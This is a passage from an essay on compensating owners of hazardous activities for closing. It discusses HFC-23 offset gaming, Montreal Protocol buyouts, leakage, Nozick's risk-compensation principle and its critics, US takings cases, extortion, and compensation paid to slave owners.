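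The regulators foresaw some of this. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) describes the limits that applied to most of the plants. A plant had to have operated for at least three years between 2001 and 2004, so nobody could build one to earn credits. Each year it could earn credits on waste up to a limit, which was its highest coolant output in the baseline years multiplied by its lowest waste rate in those years or 3%, whichever was lower. But the regulators announced the programme in 2003 and counted output through 2004, so managers had a year or more to raise their baselines. Wara found that plants did increase their waste during this period.

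The allowance also affected later production. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), Lambert Schneider found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. One factory greatly reduced or stopped its coolant production once it had used up its allowance for the year, which suggests that it had been producing coolant partly to earn credits.

Munnings and colleagues think critics have counted the unearned credits but not the uncredited reductions. The allowances stayed fixed while demand for coolant grew, so many plants destroyed gas for which they received no credit. The researchers compared the credits that 12 projects earned up to 2013 with three projections of what those plants would have emitted otherwise. On the middle projection, the unearned credits and the uncredited reductions almost exactly cancel out. On the others, once the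 researchers allow for plants gaming the rules, the result ranges from 147 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide equivalent to a saving of 503 million. The near-zero figure relies on one expert's view of how fast a single plant might grow, so it is weak evidence that the scheme broke even, though better evidence that a fixed cap limited the damage. Even if every credit had matched a real reduction, the buyers would still have paid many times what the reductions cost.

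Two Russian chemical plants earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and another potent gas, SF6, under Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme with weaker limits. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that one plant's SF6 waste rose from 2% to 16.9% of the amount it sold once it could earn credits, with no corresponding increase in useful output. Schneider estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that the projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011, then increased production of the gases to unprecedented levels. Host countries could decide whether to ask for international supervision, and only 3% of the scheme's credits came from projects that had it.

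Owners can also take payment for something they would have done anyway. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judged that about three-quarters of Joint Implementation credits were probably for emission cuts that would have happened anyway, and that using them may have raised world emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

The Clean Development Mechanism later cut the maximum waste rate it would credit from 3% to 1%. New Zealand barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits from December 2012, and the European Union did the same after April 2013. China had already taxed the revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65%. These measures reduced the windfall, but ending the payments did not oblige anyone to burn the gas. Mother Jones' *Great HFC-23 Scam* (2012) quotes a press report that some Chinese producers said they would release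 it if the money stopped. Releasing it was still legal in China and India. Munnings and colleagues estimated the possible emissions at 112 million tonnes a year. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, added the missing obligation by requiring countries that join to have factories destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable.

### Closing factories under a treaty ban

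The Montreal Protocol had already combined payment with prohibition. It required all countries to phase out CFCs, which are ozone-destroying gases used as coolants and to make foam, and gave developing countries until 2010. Richer countries financed a Multilateral Fund to help with the costs. A factory owner therefore could not expect to keep making CFCs by refusing the money, and anyone considering a new plant knew its output would soon be illegal.

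India's agreement provided $82 million over ten years. Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000) explains that the money compensated producers for losses from keeping to the annual production ceilings that India and the fund had agreed on. A producer could not earn more from the fund by increasing its output, because the ceilings and the total were both fixed. The credit factories received more whenever they made more waste, up to their cap.

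In China, more than 30 CFC and halon factories had closed with the fund's support before the later rounds of closures. According to the World Bank (2013), the whole partnership phased out over 219,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 20 years and closed the country's capacity to make CFCs and halons nearly three years ahead of schedule. The World Bank ran the programme for the fund and has an interest in presenting it well, but the early closing date is fairly easy to check.

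The fund agreed in 2013 to pay China up to $385 million to end production of HCFCs, the next group of chemicals, by 2030. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* sets out two conditions. China must close and dismantle production lines that make HCFCs only for the uses the treaty controls, and plants that receive money may not switch to making HCFCs as raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty does not limit. Without the second condition, an owner could take the payment and sell the same product to a different customer.

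The agreement also covers idle capacity. Idle lines can restart when other plants close and the price rises, so paying to scrap them may be necessary for the other closures to reduce production. But an owner who expected such payments might keep old equipment just to collect them. The covenant also does not bind producers that receive no payment. A study that Munnings and colleagues cite predicts that China's HFC-23 emissions will rise because production of HCFC-22 as a raw material will grow faster than its use as a coolant shrinks.

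The ban on CFCs also needed enforcing. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that worldwide emissions of CFC-11, a foaming gas, had risen since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level by 2019. Air measurements can show which region a gas came from but not who made it, so they don't show whether anyone who had taken the fund's money was involved. But they do show that someone found it profitable to make a banned gas in a country that had accepted payment to stop. Governments learned of it because scientists were still measuring the air.

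### When rivals expand

Closing one plant makes its product scarcer, which raises the price and encourages other producers to make more. Economists call this leakage and measure it as the increase in harm elsewhere divided by the reduction at the closed plant. If a fund pays 50 to close a plant emitting 100 tonnes and leakage is 25%, the closure prevents only 75 tonnes, so each tonne prevented costs a third more than it would without leakage.

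Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, reports that most estimates of leakage from climate policy, the share of emissions cuts offset by increases elsewhere, lie between 5% and 25%. One study whose model let firms enter and leave the market found leakage of up to 130%, which means the policy would raise total emissions. These estimates concern groups of countries cutting emissions, and buying out a single factory with many similar rivals could easily cause more leakage.

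Harstad asks what a coalition of countries should do if it cares about the climate and other countries do not. If the coalition burns less coal, the world price falls and the others burn more. If it mines less, the price rises and the others mine more. He proposes that the coalition buy coal deposits abroad and leave them in the ground, and his model identifies which deposits to buy.

Suppose coal sells for 50 a tonne, burning a tonne does harm of 20, and the price will rise to 60 once the coalition has finished buying. The coalition should buy the deposits that cost between 40 and 60 a tonne to mine. The owner of a deposit that costs 58 would make only 2 a tonne, so he will sell for little more than that, and the coalition avoids harm of 20. The owner of a deposit that costs 35 would make 25, which is more than the harm, so the coalition should leave that deposit alone.

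Buying the middle range also prevents leakage, because that range includes the deposits that foreign owners would have opened as the price rose from 50 to 60. Their remaining deposits are either cheap enough that they already mine them or too expensive to mine. The coalition can then reduce its own mining without prompting others to expand. In Harstad's model, this produces the globally efficient outcome even though some countries never join. Everyone pays the same price for fuel, so energy-intensive factories have no reason to move abroad.

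Harstad's model works because coal deposits cannot be moved or created. Factories are easier to replace, and even with coal, Harstad lists ways the prospect of payment could undermine the result. Owners may search for new deposits only to sell them to the coalition, just as a firm might build a plant in order to be bought out. They may also spend too much on making their mines cheaper to run. Finally, a country could sell a deposit and later nationalise it, so Harstad suggests leasing, where the coalition pays only while the coal stays in the ground.

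Payment can also discourage countries from joining the coalition. In a version of the model with identical countries, only three join if there is no market in deposits. If the coalition has to compensate each outsider for higher fuel prices as well as lost mining profits, only two join, because staying out pays so well. If it has to compensate only the producers, all countries may join, provided that demand for fuel responds much less to price than supply does.

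### Safeguards

A cut-off date limits payment to plants that existed before anyone could expect to be paid. The March 2011 cut-off for investments in German nuclear stations worked in a similar way. The date has to fall before the announcement, since a future date encourages people to build before it. A warning of a later ban can cause a similar rush. Harstad describes the "green paradox", in which owners who expect climate policy to reduce the value of their fuel extract it sooner. He also cites a model in which an expected crackdown on ivory increases poaching beforehand.

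Baselines should come from years that ended before the government first mentioned payment. The HFC-23 regulators could have avoided much of their trouble by ignoring output after 2002. However, an old baseline becomes less accurate as the business changes, and a plant in decline will collect money for output it would have lost anyway. Reducing the baseline each year would help if officials can estimate the decline even when the owner tries to hide it.

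A closure covenant has to bind the owner as well as the site. An owner who receives 50 to close a plant and can build another for 30 will build it unless the agreement forbids it. The China agreement addressed a narrower version of this problem by barring paid plants from making the same chemicals for use as raw material. It also required dismantling, which makes a secret restart more expensive. Paying in instalments helps too, because the fund can withhold the remainder if inspectors find the plant running again.

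These terms don't bind a newcomer who never signed them. The same problem would arise if a new company began training frontier AI after its rivals had accepted money to stop. A ban on entry does bind newcomers, because it applies rule one to new plants while existing ones are paid. The government has to pass the ban before newcomers invest, and then refuse to pay the first one that ignores it, even if a quick buyout would cost less than enforcement.

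A ban on entry also protects the plants that have not yet closed from new competitors. Each closure raises the price of the product and the profits of the remaining plants, so a government that buys them one at a time pays more for each successive plant. It can avoid this by agreeing on every plant's purchase price at the start, based on profits from before the first closure, even if the plants close over several years.

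## Whether a person forbidden to impose a risk deserves compensation

A cut-off date, a fixed baseline and a ban on entry can keep buyouts from attracting new hazards, but they don't determine whether owners who were in business before the cut-off have a right to be paid. A government may pay these owners because that is quicker than fighting them in court, or because closing their businesses without compensation would wrong them.

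Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that forbidding people to do something without compensating them can wrong them. The book defends a minimal state, limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and enforcing contracts. Nozick imagines people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them. The largest agency wants to stop outsiders from punishing its clients by unreliable methods, such as consulting tea leaves. Outsiders who may not punish anyone cannot defend themselves, so he concludes that the clients owe them protection in return. To reach that conclusion, he needed a general principle about people who are forbidden to do something because it might hurt others.

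### Nozick's argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. Some acts only might harm other people. An epileptic may drive all his life without hurting anyone.
2. Other people may forbid such an act to make themselves safer, if the risk is serious enough.
3. The ban puts some of the people it stops at a disadvantage compared with everyone else. Where daily life depends on cars, a person who may not drive has to find the money for taxis.
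4. Those who gain the extra safety must therefore compensate them for the disadvantage.

The last step depends on the other drivers' inability to tell which epileptics would never have an accident. If they could tell, they would have no reason to keep those people off the road. Instead, they stop all epileptics from driving, and Nozick asks why the harmless ones should bear the full burden of that inability.

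Nozick also considered letting people run risks and pay for any harm that results. But if the person responsible has neither money nor insurance, his victims bear the loss. Forbidding every uninsured risk would restrict liberty far too much, since many ordinary acts put somebody at risk. He proposed instead that people who are forbidden to impose a risk be compensated.

The compensation is modest. Suppose the epileptic spends $6,000 a year on taxis and would have spent $4,000 on a car. The other road users owe him the $2,000 difference, because he would have spent the rest anyway. When Nozick applies the principle to protection services, he adds that nobody owes anything to a person who can buy the substitute without hardship, which implies that a rich epileptic would get nothing.

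A man who wants to play Russian roulette on his neighbours, by pointing a partly loaded revolver at them and pulling the trigger, might not hurt anyone either. But Nozick thinks that those who stop him owe him nothing. He says the same of a manufacturer whose neighbours forbid a very efficient but dangerous process. At first he explained the difference by the kind of act, since almost everybody drives and driving matters a great deal in people's lives, whereas hardly anyone plays roulette on other people. But almost everybody also has fun and earns a living, and the roulette player and the manufacturer are doing those things in a dangerous way.

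Nozick therefore looked instead at the person's situation after the ban. A manufacturer who has to use his second most profitable process is worse off than before, but he is not disadvantaged compared with the normal situation, because he can still earn a living as others do. If the banned process were his only way to earn a living, his neighbours might owe him compensation. People who stopped someone from playing Russian roulette might also owe him compensation if his gun had 100,000 chambers and he could enjoy nothing else. Nozick admitted that both suppositions were extravagant.

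### Why he stops short of the whole loss

Nozick anticipated the objection that his principle makes no sense, since people needn't pay to use a right to forbid the act, and should leave the actor alone if they have no such right. He replied that people could have a right to forbid the act on condition that they pay.

That still leaves the question of why they may impose a price instead of making the actor an offer. Nozick answers that paying someone not to harm you differs from an ordinary purchase. A person who buys bread is better off because the baker exists, whereas a person who buys relief from a danger is only as well off as she would have been if the other party had never existed, so he has no claim to a share of her gain. This is a moral reason to prefer rule four, which limits the owner of a plant to his stopping cost, over rule three, which lets him ask for nearly the full value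 of the harm.

For acts that only risk harm, Nozick then reduced the payment from the whole loss to the disadvantage. He called this the "vector resultant" of opposing considerations, a physics term for the combined effect of forces that pull in different directions. The actor's dangerousness is a reason to pay nothing, while the chance that he will never hurt anyone is a reason to pay for the whole loss. Nozick insisted that he was not just splitting the difference, but the metaphor does not explain why the payment should equal the disadvantage rather than, say, 80% of the loss.

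The two measures come closer together as a ban takes away more of a normal life. Nozick doubts that it is ever legitimate to lock people up for predicted crimes that depend on choices they have yet to make. Where such detention is legitimate, he thinks the public might have to house the detainees in a guarded resort with hotels and recreation, pleasant enough that others would want to get in. A closure seldom disrupts the lives of a company's shareholders that much.

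Nozick expected the payment to prevent bad bans, since people who gained less from the added safety than the ban cost its targets would be unable or unwilling to pay. Rule four applies the same test, but Nozick's lower price allows more bans. If a ban costs a manufacturer 100 without putting him at a disadvantage, his neighbours can impose it without paying him, even if it is worth only 5 to them, and his only protection is the requirement that the risk be serious.

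Nozick could not say how serious a risk must be to violate someone's rights. He considered a threshold of expected harm, but in his tradition stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Suppose the $20 billion of harm from an escape at the pathogen laboratory would fall equally on a million people. The expected harm to each person is then $40 a year on the experts' higher estimate of the risk and $2 on the lower one, both more than a penny.

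### Whether anyone has a claim to impose a risk

Nozick's reply about a conditional right did not satisfy several critics. The philosopher Jeffrey Paul argued that if a risky activity violates rights, preventing it is self-defence and nobody owes the violator anything, but if it violates no rights, preventing it is itself a wrong.

But philosophers of rights commonly accept a middle case. They distinguish violating a right, which is wrong, from infringing it, which may be justified. In Joel Feinberg's well-known example, a backpacker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He does nothing wrong, yet he owes the owner for the furniture. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, treats a duty to compensate as the typical result of a permissible infringement. According to Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation,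 and Luck Egalitarianism*, many theorists of rights agree that anyone who infringes a claim and causes its holder a loss must compensate the holder at least in part.

This shows that Nozick's conditional right is coherent, but the cabin owner had a right to his furniture before the backpacker arrived. To deserve compensation, a manufacturer needs a comparable right to expose his neighbours to danger. If the neighbours have a right not to face that danger, he is in the backpacker's position and owes them compensation.

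A right against every risk, however small, would be hard to defend. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* gives the example of smoke that causes a small risk of minor skin irritation. If that infringed people's rights over their own skin, nobody could light a fire without the consent of everyone it might affect. So people must be allowed to impose some risks without asking. Someone stopped from lighting an ordinary fire loses a liberty that everyone else keeps, and has a fair complaint. The complaint weakens as the danger grows, so the people who run the greatest hazards have the least claim to compensation on this ground, though they usually lose the most money from a ban.

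### What counts as normal

*Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a 1977 Arizona Law Review article by the philosopher Joshua Rabinowitz, gives the fullest criticism of the principle. Nozick conceded that he had no theory of disadvantage, and Rabinowitz asks what normal situation disadvantage should be measured against. If the normal situation is the average standard of living in a society, it changes whenever many rich or poor people move in or out, and so does the compensation for a ban. Nozick also did not explain how much to pay someone who was already below the normal level and took the risk to reach it.

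The standard is harder still to apply to companies. A government that closes one nuclear power station and lets its rivals run puts that operator at a clear disadvantage, but if it closes every station in the country, no operator is at a disadvantage compared with the others. An investor with a small stake in each company can live normally either way. An employee may lose the only trade he knows, but the ban does not directly forbid him anything. Rabinowitz doubts that Nozick would give workers any right to complain about losing their jobs because somebody else's activity has ended.

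It is also hard to decide what counts as one activity. In his doctoral thesis, Rabinowitz (1978) supposes that one man owns several factories that together frighten their neighbours, who may tell him to reduce the danger or close. He then sells each factory to a different buyer, and the danger stays the same. Nozick's principle applies to each person's acts separately, so if no single factory is dangerous enough to ban, the neighbours can no longer stop any of them.

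Nozick recognised that risks add up and that people without a government have no good way of choosing which ones to allow. He thought they could escape this inconvenience by agreeing on common rules. Rabinowitz replies that a factory owner who gains from the danger can refuse to agree. Rabinowitz would rather judge public rules about risk by their results and let democratic procedures decide who makes them.

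Nozick's defence was that he had left the principle "in a somewhat fuzzy state" and needed only something like it to be right. That may be enough for the epileptic, whose disadvantage is obvious, but it leaves almost entirely open how much compensation a company should receive.

### Who can afford to be safe

If people must pay to stop a danger, poor people will have to live with dangers that rich people can pay to end. A neighbourhood that cannot raise the money to close a factory, for example, must put up with it. This objection applies to rule four as well as to Nozick.

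Nozick argued that subsistence farmers who restrain somebody dangerous need to compensate him only until they are as badly off as he is. Rabinowitz shows that this limit protects the poor by leaving some owners without compensation. Suppose very poor people move next to a long-standing factory that is dangerous enough to ban. They can order the owner to make it safe or close it, and they owe him nothing because he will still be better off than they are. If he buys their consent, the next family to arrive can make the same demand.

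The factory was there first, which one would expect to matter. Rabinowitz points out that the usual reason to give this weight is that doing so encourages owners to improve their property, and that Nozick cannot use this reason because it concerns the good effects of a general rule, not anyone's natural rights.

The principle also makes the amount of risk a person may impose depend on his wealth. Rabinowitz imagines poor people who use charitable donations to open a factory that uses a dangerous process, because nothing else will lift them out of poverty. Their neighbours must either pay them enough to end their disadvantage or accept the danger until the business has made its owners comfortable. A rich owner would have to stop using the same process at once, without compensation.

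Both results come from making the endangered people pay directly. A public fund could pay for closing both the charity's factory and the one beside the poor newcomers, so that nobody's safety would depend on how rich the neighbours are. Taxpayers would have to contribute whether or not they were in danger, which Nozick's minimal state could hardly justify. Someone who accepts ordinary taxation can agree with Nozick that harmless people should not bear the whole burden of a precaution, but reject his view about who pays.

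### Reliance, demoralization and public burdens

Nozick's principle gives little to most owners of hazardous businesses, so those who want to pay them usually argue on other grounds.

One argument for compensation is reliance. A person who builds a plant that will last forty years has to trust that the rules will not change in the fifth, because he cannot recover the money if they do. The argument is strongest when the state encouraged him to build, and it supports a claim for unrecovered investment more than one for lost profits. It can become circular, though, because if everybody knows that the state may ban dangerous activities without paying, nobody can reasonably rely on being paid. Reliance therefore cannot settle what the rule on compensation should be, but it is a good reason for a government to keep to the rule it has led people to expect.

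Frank Michelman, one of the legal scholars whose work on pollution Calabresi and Melamed built on, compared the costs of paying and not paying compensation in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, a 1967 article in the Harvard Law Review. When a government takes someone's property or livelihood without paying, it causes resentment, and other owners who see this become anxious and invest less. Michelman called these losses demoralization costs. Paying compensation has settlement costs, which come from valuing the losses and settling disputes. He argued that a government should pay when settlement costs are lower than demoralization costs, and should drop the measure if each cost exceeds the measure's gains.

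Suppose closing a plant would leave society 50 better off, before counting the costs of demoralization or settlement. If closing it without payment would cause demoralization of 20 and settling the owner's claim would cost 5, the government should close the plant and pay. If settling would instead cost 30, it should close the plant and not pay. If demoralization would cost 60 and settlement 70, the plant should stay open.

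Michelman's argument about demoralization conflicts with Kaplow's argument that compensation makes investors careless. Both concern how other investors react to the government's treatment of the first one, and that reaction depends on why they think the government acted. If they believe it closed a plant because the plant was dangerous, a bakery owner has no reason to worry, but the owner of another dangerous plant does, and that worry is useful. If the danger looks like an excuse, the bakery owner will worry too. Demoralization is therefore a good reason to pay compensation when the evidence of danger is disputed and a weak one when the evidence is clear.

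The public-burden argument comes from *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A shipyard failed to finish boats it was building for the US Navy, and the government took over the hulls. Suppliers whom the shipyard had not paid held liens on the hulls, which are claims enforceable against a particular piece of property. Creditors cannot enforce liens against government property, so the suppliers lost their security. The Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate them. Justice Hugo Black explained that the constitutional guarantee of compensation exists to stop the government from making a few people bear a burden that in fairness belongs to the whole public.

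Advocates of buyouts like this principle because the whole public gains when a hazard ends. But the suppliers had endangered nobody. For a hazardous plant, one first has to decide whether the public should bear the cost of ending the danger or whether it is a business cost the owner had so far avoided.

### The polluter-pays principle

The polluter-pays principle puts that cost on the owner. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted it in 1972, and the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment included a version of it. In the OECD's version, polluters bear the cost of the measures that authorities require to keep the environment in an acceptable state. If taxpayers bore it instead, the polluter's product would sell for less than its full cost, and people would buy too much of it.

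Nozick took a similar view of pollution in the same chapter. He thought that if aircraft noise lowers the value of homes near an airport, the flights should continue only if passengers benefit by more than the homeowners lose. The airlines, and ultimately their passengers, should then compensate the homeowners, perhaps by paying for soundproofing and any remaining loss in value. So Nozick would make those who benefit from a known harm pay its victims. He would have potential victims compensate the actor only when they ban something that may never hurt them.

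The polluter-pays principle is weaker against an owner who wants payment only for closing early. The OECD was concerned with filters and treatment works, and it later accepted temporary aid to help firms adjust to new rules. An owner can also object that the principle assumes he is the cause of the harm, which he disputes. Coase had pointed out that a conflict between two land uses has two causes, since there would be no harm if the neighbour were somewhere else. This is a fair point about a feedlot and a new town, but it has little force against people a thousand miles from a pathogen laboratory, who would be at risk from an escape wherever they lived.

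These arguments lead to very different payments. The earlier firm has a market value of 300, or 100 if it had to insure its risk. Suppose that it cannot move and still has 100 of its investment to recover.

| Argument | What the firm would receive for closing |
|---|---|
| Nozick's principle | Nothing, unless the owners have no other way to earn a living |
| Reliance | About 100, the unrecovered investment |
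| Demoralization | Enough to reassure other investors, if a settlement is cheap to reach |
| Public burden | 300, or 100 if the uninsured risk was the firm's own cost |
| Polluter pays | Nothing |

### How American courts draw the line

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Judges have had to decide when a ban on using property amounts to taking it, and for a long time they did not count a ban on a harmful use as a taking.

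Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, when brewing was legal there. Kansas then prohibited alcohol, which cut the brewery's value from $10,000 to at most $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because he still owned the building and could use it for any lawful purpose. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915) a brickyard owner had bought his land when it was outside Los Angeles. The city grew around him, absorbed the area and banned brickmaking there. He put the land's value at about $800,000 with the brickyard and $60,000 without it, and complained that brickyards in other districts could keep operating. He also lost, as Spur would have against a city that grew in the same way.

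Nobody had deliberately created the danger in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Red cedars can carry a fungus that does them little harm but ruins apples, and Virginia ordered owners to cut down cedars growing near orchards. Miller received $100 for the cost of felling his trees and could keep the wood, but he got nothing for the loss of the living trees. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone reasoned that Virginia had to choose between cedars and apples, and that doing nothing would also have been a choice. Calabresi and Melamed started from the same observation in 1972.

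The Supreme Court set out the usual modern test in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), after the city refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark, build an office tower above it. Judges consider how much the owner loses, how far the rule upsets the expectations on which he invested, and what kind of action the government took. The tower would have earned the railway company that owned the terminal at least $3 million a year in rent, but the company lost the case because it could go on running the station as before. Owners seldom win under this test.

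*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) limited the line of decisions that began with Mugler's brewery. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before a new state law barred him from building houses on them. The trial judge found that the ban made the land worthless. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a legislature can nearly always describe what it forbids as a harm, so whether it must pay cannot depend on that description. If a rule removes all economic value from land, the state must compensate the owner unless its existing property and nuisance law already made the use unlawful. South Carolina later bought the lots and sold them for building.

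Scalia's exception covers many serious hazards. His example was a nuclear power station that turns out to stand on an earthquake fault. The government could order its removal without compensating the owner, because the law had never entitled him to run a station there, even though nobody knew about the fault when he built it. The rule about total loss is also hard for a business to use, since the owner of a closed factory can usually still sell the land. A temporary halt rarely counts as a total loss either. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month stop on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking.

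### Which facts make an owner look owed

Owners asking for payment usually argue first that they started lawfully. This clears them of blame, but it was also true of Mugler and Hadacheck, and it is true of most owners of hazardous plants, since a newly discovered danger is nearly always legal at first. A lawful start counts for more if the state gave the owner something definite, such as the electricity quantities Germany allotted to its nuclear companies in 2002.

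The lack of a warning is better evidence, because it bears on what the owner could have done differently. A person who invests once a ban is under public discussion has probably paid less for the business and accepted that risk. A warning can also come from inside the business. An owner whose own engineers told him of the danger knew more than the legislature did, and should have expected a ban.

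The public's benefit from an owner's work is usually a weak argument for compensating him, because the public has already paid for it in the price of the beer or the bricks. He has a better claim if he gave something away, as a laboratory does when it publishes its research, or if he built the plant at the government's request for less than it was worth. Rabinowitz asks what the neighbours owe when they gain more than safety from a ban, for example by attracting new industry, and Nozick gave no answer. Webb gained 1,300 lots that it could sell, and it seems fair to have asked it for some of that gain.

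An unusual loss is the strongest reason for compensation when the owner's rivals may continue the same activity. The owner then pays for a precaution that equally dangerous competitors avoid, which was Hadacheck's complaint. A large loss is a weaker reason when the whole industry suffers it, and weaker still when the owners hold shares in many companies, since investors diversify to protect themselves against such losses.

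By these standards, the employees often have a better claim to compensation than the owner. They took lawful jobs, they probably knew less about the danger than he did, and they cannot spread their risk by working for many employers at once. But American takings law does not compensate them when the plant closes, because it does not treat an ordinary job as property. Any money for them has to come from the terms of a buyout or from a separate law.

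## Paying wrongdoers and people who threaten

The arguments for compensating owners apply well to someone like Hadacheck, who made bricks to sell them and was there before his neighbours. They apply much less well to a slave owner, who wrongs the people he holds even where the law allows it. They do not apply at all to a racketeer, who threatens to break a shopkeeper's windows only because she may pay him not to.

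People who oppose a buyout often call it extortion, whichever of these actors would be paid. Extortion means getting money by threatening to make somebody worse off, so whether the charge is right depends on the baseline used to judge "worse off". A racketeer who breaks a shopkeeper's windows makes her worse off, but a baker who keeps his bread until a customer pays leaves the customer no worse off than before he opened his shop. A factory owner who wants 100 to stop his smoke is harder to classify. He is offering his neighbour an improvement on the smoky air she breathed last year, but he is threatening her if the baseline is clean air to which she has a right.

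Most of the disagreement comes from the questions of what the actor would do if nobody could pay him and what he has a right to do.

| Actor | Would do it even if nobody could pay | Has a right to do it | Effect of paying him |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brickmaker who was there before the houses | Yes | Yes | Covers a real loss |
| A slave owner | Yes | No | May end a wrong sooner, though he had no right to what he loses |
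| A landowner who plans an ugly building only to sell a promise not to build it | No | Yes | Rewards the threat |
| A racketeer | No | No | Rewards the threat |

### Nozick's unproductive exchanges

The landowner comes from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where Nozick asks when one person may charge another for leaving her alone. He calls an exchange unproductive only if the buyer would be no worse off had the seller never existed, and also no worse off if nobody could make the exchange. Suppose a man wants to put up a hideous building on his own land. His neighbour would be better off without him, but paying him not to build is a productive exchange, because otherwise he would build. Now suppose he has no wish to build and draws up the plan only so that she will pay him to drop it. If the law made such sales impossible, he would drop the plan and she would keep her view without paying, so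 the exchange is unproductive.

In *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, Wysocki (2024) reports that Nozick thought unproductiveness was a sufficient reason to prohibit an exchange. Wysocki finds it plausible that there is at least some reason to ban unproductive exchanges, since the payment merely moves money from one person to another.

Nozick also considered a seller with mixed motives. An author researching a book discovers a secret that would help it sell, and the person it concerns wants it left out. Nozick lets the author charge for the royalties he would lose, but not the highest price he could get. If the secret is worth $5,000 in royalties and the person would pay $50,000 to keep it out, the author may ask for $5,000, which is his stopping cost and the sum rule four would give him.

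Limiting payment to the stopping cost also reduces the need to determine owners' motives, which are easy to hide. The landowner with the sham plan can hire an architect to make it look real, but he loses only the architect's fee by not building. The limit also works when an owner's motives change. He may open a plant honestly, then keep it running after its profits disappear in the hope that the city will buy him out. By then his stopping cost is about zero, so he gains only if the court overestimates his loss, as with hazards built to be bought out.

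### Who is extorting whom

Courts have worried about extortion by victims too. Krier and Schwab imagine a plant whose pollution does $100,000 of harm to a resident and would cost $1,000,000 to stop. If the judge grants her an injunction, she can sell it back to the plant for a joint gain of $900,000, and she may hold out for a price of nearly $1,000,000. Lawyers who call this extortion recommend damages instead, so that the plant pays her $100,000 and keeps the entire $900,000 gain.

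Krier and Schwab find this very strange, because neither side had a prior claim to the surplus. They write that the judge extorts all of it from the resident to prevent her from extorting part of it. They also doubt that she would have bargained so well, since the plant's owner may be the better bluffer. They concede that one difference might matter, since the plant loses money if talks fail, while she only misses a gain.

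Rule four is open to the same criticism. If the figures are reversed, so that the harm is $1,000,000 and stopping costs $100,000, rule four gives the plant's owner $100,000 and leaves his neighbours $900,000 better off. Nozick would approve, since he thought the owner had no claim to a share of that gain.

But Nozick's comparison with a world without the seller also counts against the resident who holds the injunction. The plant would do just as well if she had never lived there, so by this reasoning she too should accept only compensation for her own loss, even though the smoke falls on her land. Similarly, the buyer of an empty lot could have had it for nothing if its owner had never existed, but nobody thinks the owner is an extortionist for making a profit. The comparison is useful only after someone has decided who holds the entitlement, which is usually what the parties are fighting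 about.

### Paying slave owners

In 1833 the British Parliament passed a law freeing more than 800,000 enslaved people and granted their owners £20 million in compensation, or about £25 for each person freed. Anson and Bennett (2022), in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, describe this sum as an unprecedented peacetime addition to the national debt. The government borrowed £15 million through a syndicate led by the financiers Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and provided the other £5 million in government stock.

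Parliament based each colony's share of the compensation on market value. According to Milestone Documents' *Act for the Abolition of Slavery throughout the British Colonies*, commissioners multiplied the number of slaves in a colony by their average sale price over the eight years to the end of 1830. Those years had passed before Parliament acted, so owners could not bid up prices to increase their share. By Anson and Bennett's figures, owners received about £31 per enslaved person in Mauritius and about £21 in Barbados.

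Besides the money, the owners received unpaid labour. The law freed children under six at once, but made everyone else "apprenticed labourers", who had to keep working for the same masters for up to 45 hours a week. Field workers were to serve until August 1840 and others until August 1838. According to King's Collections, the unpaid work took up three quarters of the working week. A master could sell or bequeath his right to an apprentice's labour, provided he did not separate the apprentice from a spouse, parent or child. Parliament gave the freed people no money. The Caribbean colonies ended the system for everyone in 1838.

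One section of the law came very close to rule four. An apprentice could buy an early discharge, even if the master objected, by paying the appraised value of the remaining service. The victim could therefore end the wrong by compensating the master for the lost service, but had to find the money after working without wages until then.

In April 1862, during the Civil War, the US Congress freed the slaves of the District of Columbia immediately and without apprenticeship. Under the *District of Columbia Emancipation Act* (text from Teaching American History), three commissioners set the payments to owners, which could average no more than $300 per freed person. Owners had to swear loyalty to the United States, and those who had aided the rebellion got nothing. Owners also could not claim for slaves brought into the District after the law passed, which stopped them from importing people to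 collect payment. Congress set aside $1 million for owners. It also offered up to $100 for each black resident who chose to emigrate, but gave nothing to those who stayed.

The commissioners approved 930 petitions covering 2,989 people, according to the National Archives' *The District of Columbia Emancipation Act*. The scheme did not become a model. Lincoln had offered federal money to any state that adopted gradual emancipation, but no state accepted. Congress had the power to impose a price only in the capital, and the states were free to refuse its offer, as an owner is under rule three.

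### What was owed and what was worth paying

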